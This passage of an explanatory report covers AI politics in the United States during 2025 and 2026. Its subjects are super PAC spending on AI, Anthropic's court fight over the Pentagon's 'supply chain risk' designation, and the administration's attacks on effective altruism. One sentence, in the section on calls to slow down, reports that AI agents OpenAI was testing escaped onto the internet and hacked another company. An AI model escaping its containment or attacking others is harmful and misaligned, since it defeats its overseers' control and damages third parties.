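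Anthropic defended its first gift as a counterweight, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards while few were organising on the other side. That was fair in February. By November the AI safety and populist super PACs had outspent the industry's by about 1.6 to 1, so the defence now depends on whether other political spending is counted. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the cycle, mostly to help Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests. With those sums included, the advocates of stricter rules were still well behind.

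Even so, Public First would find it hard to campaign for a rule that Anthropic, its largest known donor, opposed. Coefficient Giving would have the same problem if it came to rely on donors with AI shares. The best counterargument is that most of the election money didn't come from Anthropic, but the secrecy about the other donors makes this impossible to check.

### The crypto industry's example

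Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two of their biggest donors, Andreessen and Horowitz. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and hardly mentioned cryptocurrency in their adverts. The plan was to make an example of a few critics so that other politicians would keep quiet. Fairshake's side won 52 (85 per cent) of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. Leading the Future's rate in 2026 was almost exactly the same, but Fairshake's wins included 12 battleground seats.

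The plan worked less well for AI than it had for cryptocurrency. Few voters had strong views about cryptocurrency in 2024, so politicians could give way to the industry without hurting themselves politically. By 2026 most voters disliked what AI companies were doing, and giving way did hurt politicians. Cryptocurrency's critics also had no rich companies on their side, whereas Bores's supporters could outspend his attackers within months. Some employees of Leading the Future's donors objected too. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

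Brown defeated Husted in November to return to the Senate, after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centres. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, more than the two AI networks combined, and also did badly in the election.

Leading the Future has kept some advantages. Blocking a federal law is easier than passing one, and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That means Republican votes, which Public First had tried hard to win. In July, Public First announced a $15 million project to build conservative support (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Most of its Republican candidates then lost.

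Leading the Future can't be sure that the winners it backed will support its aims either. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat it helped elect, wants "federal guardrails" for AI. It also spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and publicly supports state AI laws. The group has just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

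## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of frightening people for commercial gain. Anthropic then refused to drop two conditions on military use of its models, and the heads of several AI companies called for AI development to slow down. Within a year of Sacks's accusation, the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism by name.

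### From one company to a movement

Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that AI was "more akin to something grown than something made". Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) that Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

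Dario Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had opposed only one provision of Trump's tax bill, the moratorium on state AI laws. He said it had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was too slow, and had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. These points answer the charge about start-ups fairly well, but Anthropic did support state regulation.

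In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought their sincerity made the company hypocritical, because when worried people build AI, everyone else feels free to build it too.

In November Sacks shifted his criticism from the company to the movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. The figure came from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups worried about existential risk and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. As evidence that the spending had worked,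 Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The poll shows that Americans are warier of AI than the Chinese are, but it doesn't explain why. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. If donors had bought public opinion, extinction should have been among the public's top worries, but it came last in a 2025 poll.

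### Two conditions on a military contract

Anthropic had been on good terms with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department began using Claude in March 2025 and that July awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began insisting in September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

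Anthropic said Claude wasn't ready for safe use in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who had the right to decide how the military used Claude than about what it would use Claude for.

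On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, took three steps, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists:

- they told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products;
- they barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even if it had nothing to do with the military;
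- they designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The Pentagon had used two different laws to make the designation, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

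| | District court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Early ruling | March: blocked the government's measures | April: left the designation in place |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | Claim rejected |

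In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The government justified the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Michael wrote the memo after the government had taken two of the three measures, and he assumed that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, which it couldn't do.

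Lin also pointed to other government dealings with Anthropic that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that officials were also still discussing work with Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

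The appeals court in Washington took the Pentagon's fear more seriously. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that the company would change the model to block missions the contract allowed. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

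In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to nearly every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That worry seems justified, because the majority read "manipulate" to include simply operating or controlling a product, which most software suppliers do.

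On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors using it for Pentagon work, but the rest of the government may use it.

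### The calls to slow down

Hegseth linked the contract to effective altruism. He accused the philosophy of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The attacks multiplied in September, after people inside AI companies had begun asking for a slower pace over the summer.

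In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

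Later that month, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone, as Yáñez-Richards reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

Of the four company heads, only Amodei has close ties to effective altruism, and he denies being a member. Some of the 1,100 employees are probably effective altruists, since the movement has sent many people into AI safety jobs, but nobody has published a count. Coxon's position is unclear.

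In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the conservative blogger DataRepublican describes how the label spread anyway. Coxon's post drew about 170 million views, and right-wing users of X suspected a coordinated campaign. They looked up who funded groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and kept finding effective altruists.

In mid-September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian", and Hegseth called it "defective altruism". A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" by the people who had warned about climate change. He wrote that the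 only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

Peter Singer at first thought the "Americanism" post was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness.

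### The administration's case

Trump's officials think regulation or a slowdown would let China take the lead in AI and could also sink the American stock market, which depends heavily on AI shares. The worry about China is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one to the July letter and the appeal to the Security Council, which both asked for international action. Amodei argued in 2025 that selling advanced chips to China endangered America's lead more than any state law did, and Trump later agreed to allow some of those sales.

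**Control of the military.** Trump said he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate "how our great military fights and wins wars". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the argument more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

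This is probably the administration's best argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. It justifies ending the contract, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but it doesn't justify making contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence. It also has little to do with effective altruism, since many people who have never heard of the movement oppose mass surveillance.

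The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, said the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years and hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). That total probably includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, made about $519 million in AI grants in 2024 and 2025 combined.

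Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, says effective altruism has no leader, and Adelstein finds it "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks does. But a movement without a leader can still depend on a few donors. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows in Senate offices and analysts at RAND, and Public First Action has kept many of its donors secret. Sacks, himself an unelected adviser from a venture capital firm, would be more convincing if he applied the same objection to the AI industry's money.

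Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls the movement a "secular cult" that puts calculation above duties to family, God and country. It cites a 2015 article in which William MacAskill and Amanda Askell argued that killing predators such as lions might reduce animal suffering. DataRepublican points to research by the think tank Rethink Priorities that gives 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one human, though she concedes its researchers don't claim to have found absolute ratios.

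The disagreement is real, because MacAskill's definition of effective altruism rules out treating compatriots as mattering more than foreigners, and "Americanism" is a fair name for the opposite view. The conflict is smaller in practice, since the Giving What We Can pledge leaves members most of their income for their families and hardly any of the movement's money goes to shrimp welfare.

*The Economist* agreed with some of this. In an editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, it called the movement "admirable, but dangerous" and said the movement plays down ordinary duties, such as keeping promises, in its arithmetic. But *The Economist* thought the administration was attacking effective altruists because that was easier than answering their arguments about AI, and it credited them with predicting AI's rapid progress.

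Critics on the left distrust both sides. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gave Silicon Valley's rich a moral excuse for amassing money and power. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, treated the attacks as a chance to explain the movement. He said its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misread them, and that it would be false to say effective altruism is AI safety. He added that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. That was true, but AI funding has now roughly caught up.

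### Did the attacks work?

The slogans don't seem to have reassured anyone about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the campaign began. Her article appeared about a week after the "Americanism" post, so the poll can't show much about the slogans' effect. But views of AI were no more favourable in NBC's exit poll in November.

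Americans disliked AI well before September. In a poll NBC News published by the spring of 2026, voters viewed AI more negatively on balance than they viewed the immigration agency ICE, according to Transformer. Coxon's post and OpenAI's runaway agents also frightened people during the same months, so opinion might have soured even faster without the attacks. A pollster could test this by describing the same AI law to two random groups, telling only one of them that effective altruists support it, and comparing the answers.

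The effective altruist label can only discredit AI rules among people who recognise it. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, said most of the public reacted to the movement with "Who are you guys?" The administration may have introduced many of them to effective altruism. Robinson said in November that the movement was "on an up right now", citing attendance at its New York conference, but the people who attend are not typical of those who saw the slogans.

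The attacks may have been aimed more at Republican politicians than at the public. A senator who privately wants safety tests has more to fear from being called an effective altruist than from poll results. Forlini reports worries that the campaign could break up an emerging bipartisan agreement.

### Trump's change of tone

The administration had been moving towards some oversight of AI before it attacked people for wanting more. In an earlier speech, Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. But by May 2026 the White House was preparing to vet the most powerful models because models such as Mythos had become so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*,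 sees the same shift in two directives Trump issued in June.

Trump then softened his public position on whether AI was dangerous, but much less on whether other governments should have a say. On 4 October, less than three weeks after his first "hoax" post, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

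### Allies who aren't effective altruists

Gage divides AI politics into six factions, and the AI safety camp that grew out of effective altruism is only one of them. Others include the AI populists who spent money in the midterms and the "MAGA populists", who support Trump but distrust large technology firms. Many MAGA populists voted against data centres. Researchers in AI ethics have for years pressed for rules on discrimination and privacy.

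Humans First shows that AI politics has moved far from its philosophical origins but is hard to separate from them. The group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought together left-wing organisers and an associate of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said the left and right worked too differently to share one organisation.

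Jordan Schachtel, who publishes *The Dossier*, suspected that effective altruists had put a conservative "wrapper" on their own product. Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that she didn't know who he was. She had got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves.

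Her account is plausible, because people can be angry about that without holding a theory about future generations. Schachtel is right about the group's origins, but the people who joined later had their own reasons. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Such a requirement would be stricter than anything in Biden's executive order and close to the licensing that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy proposed in 2023.
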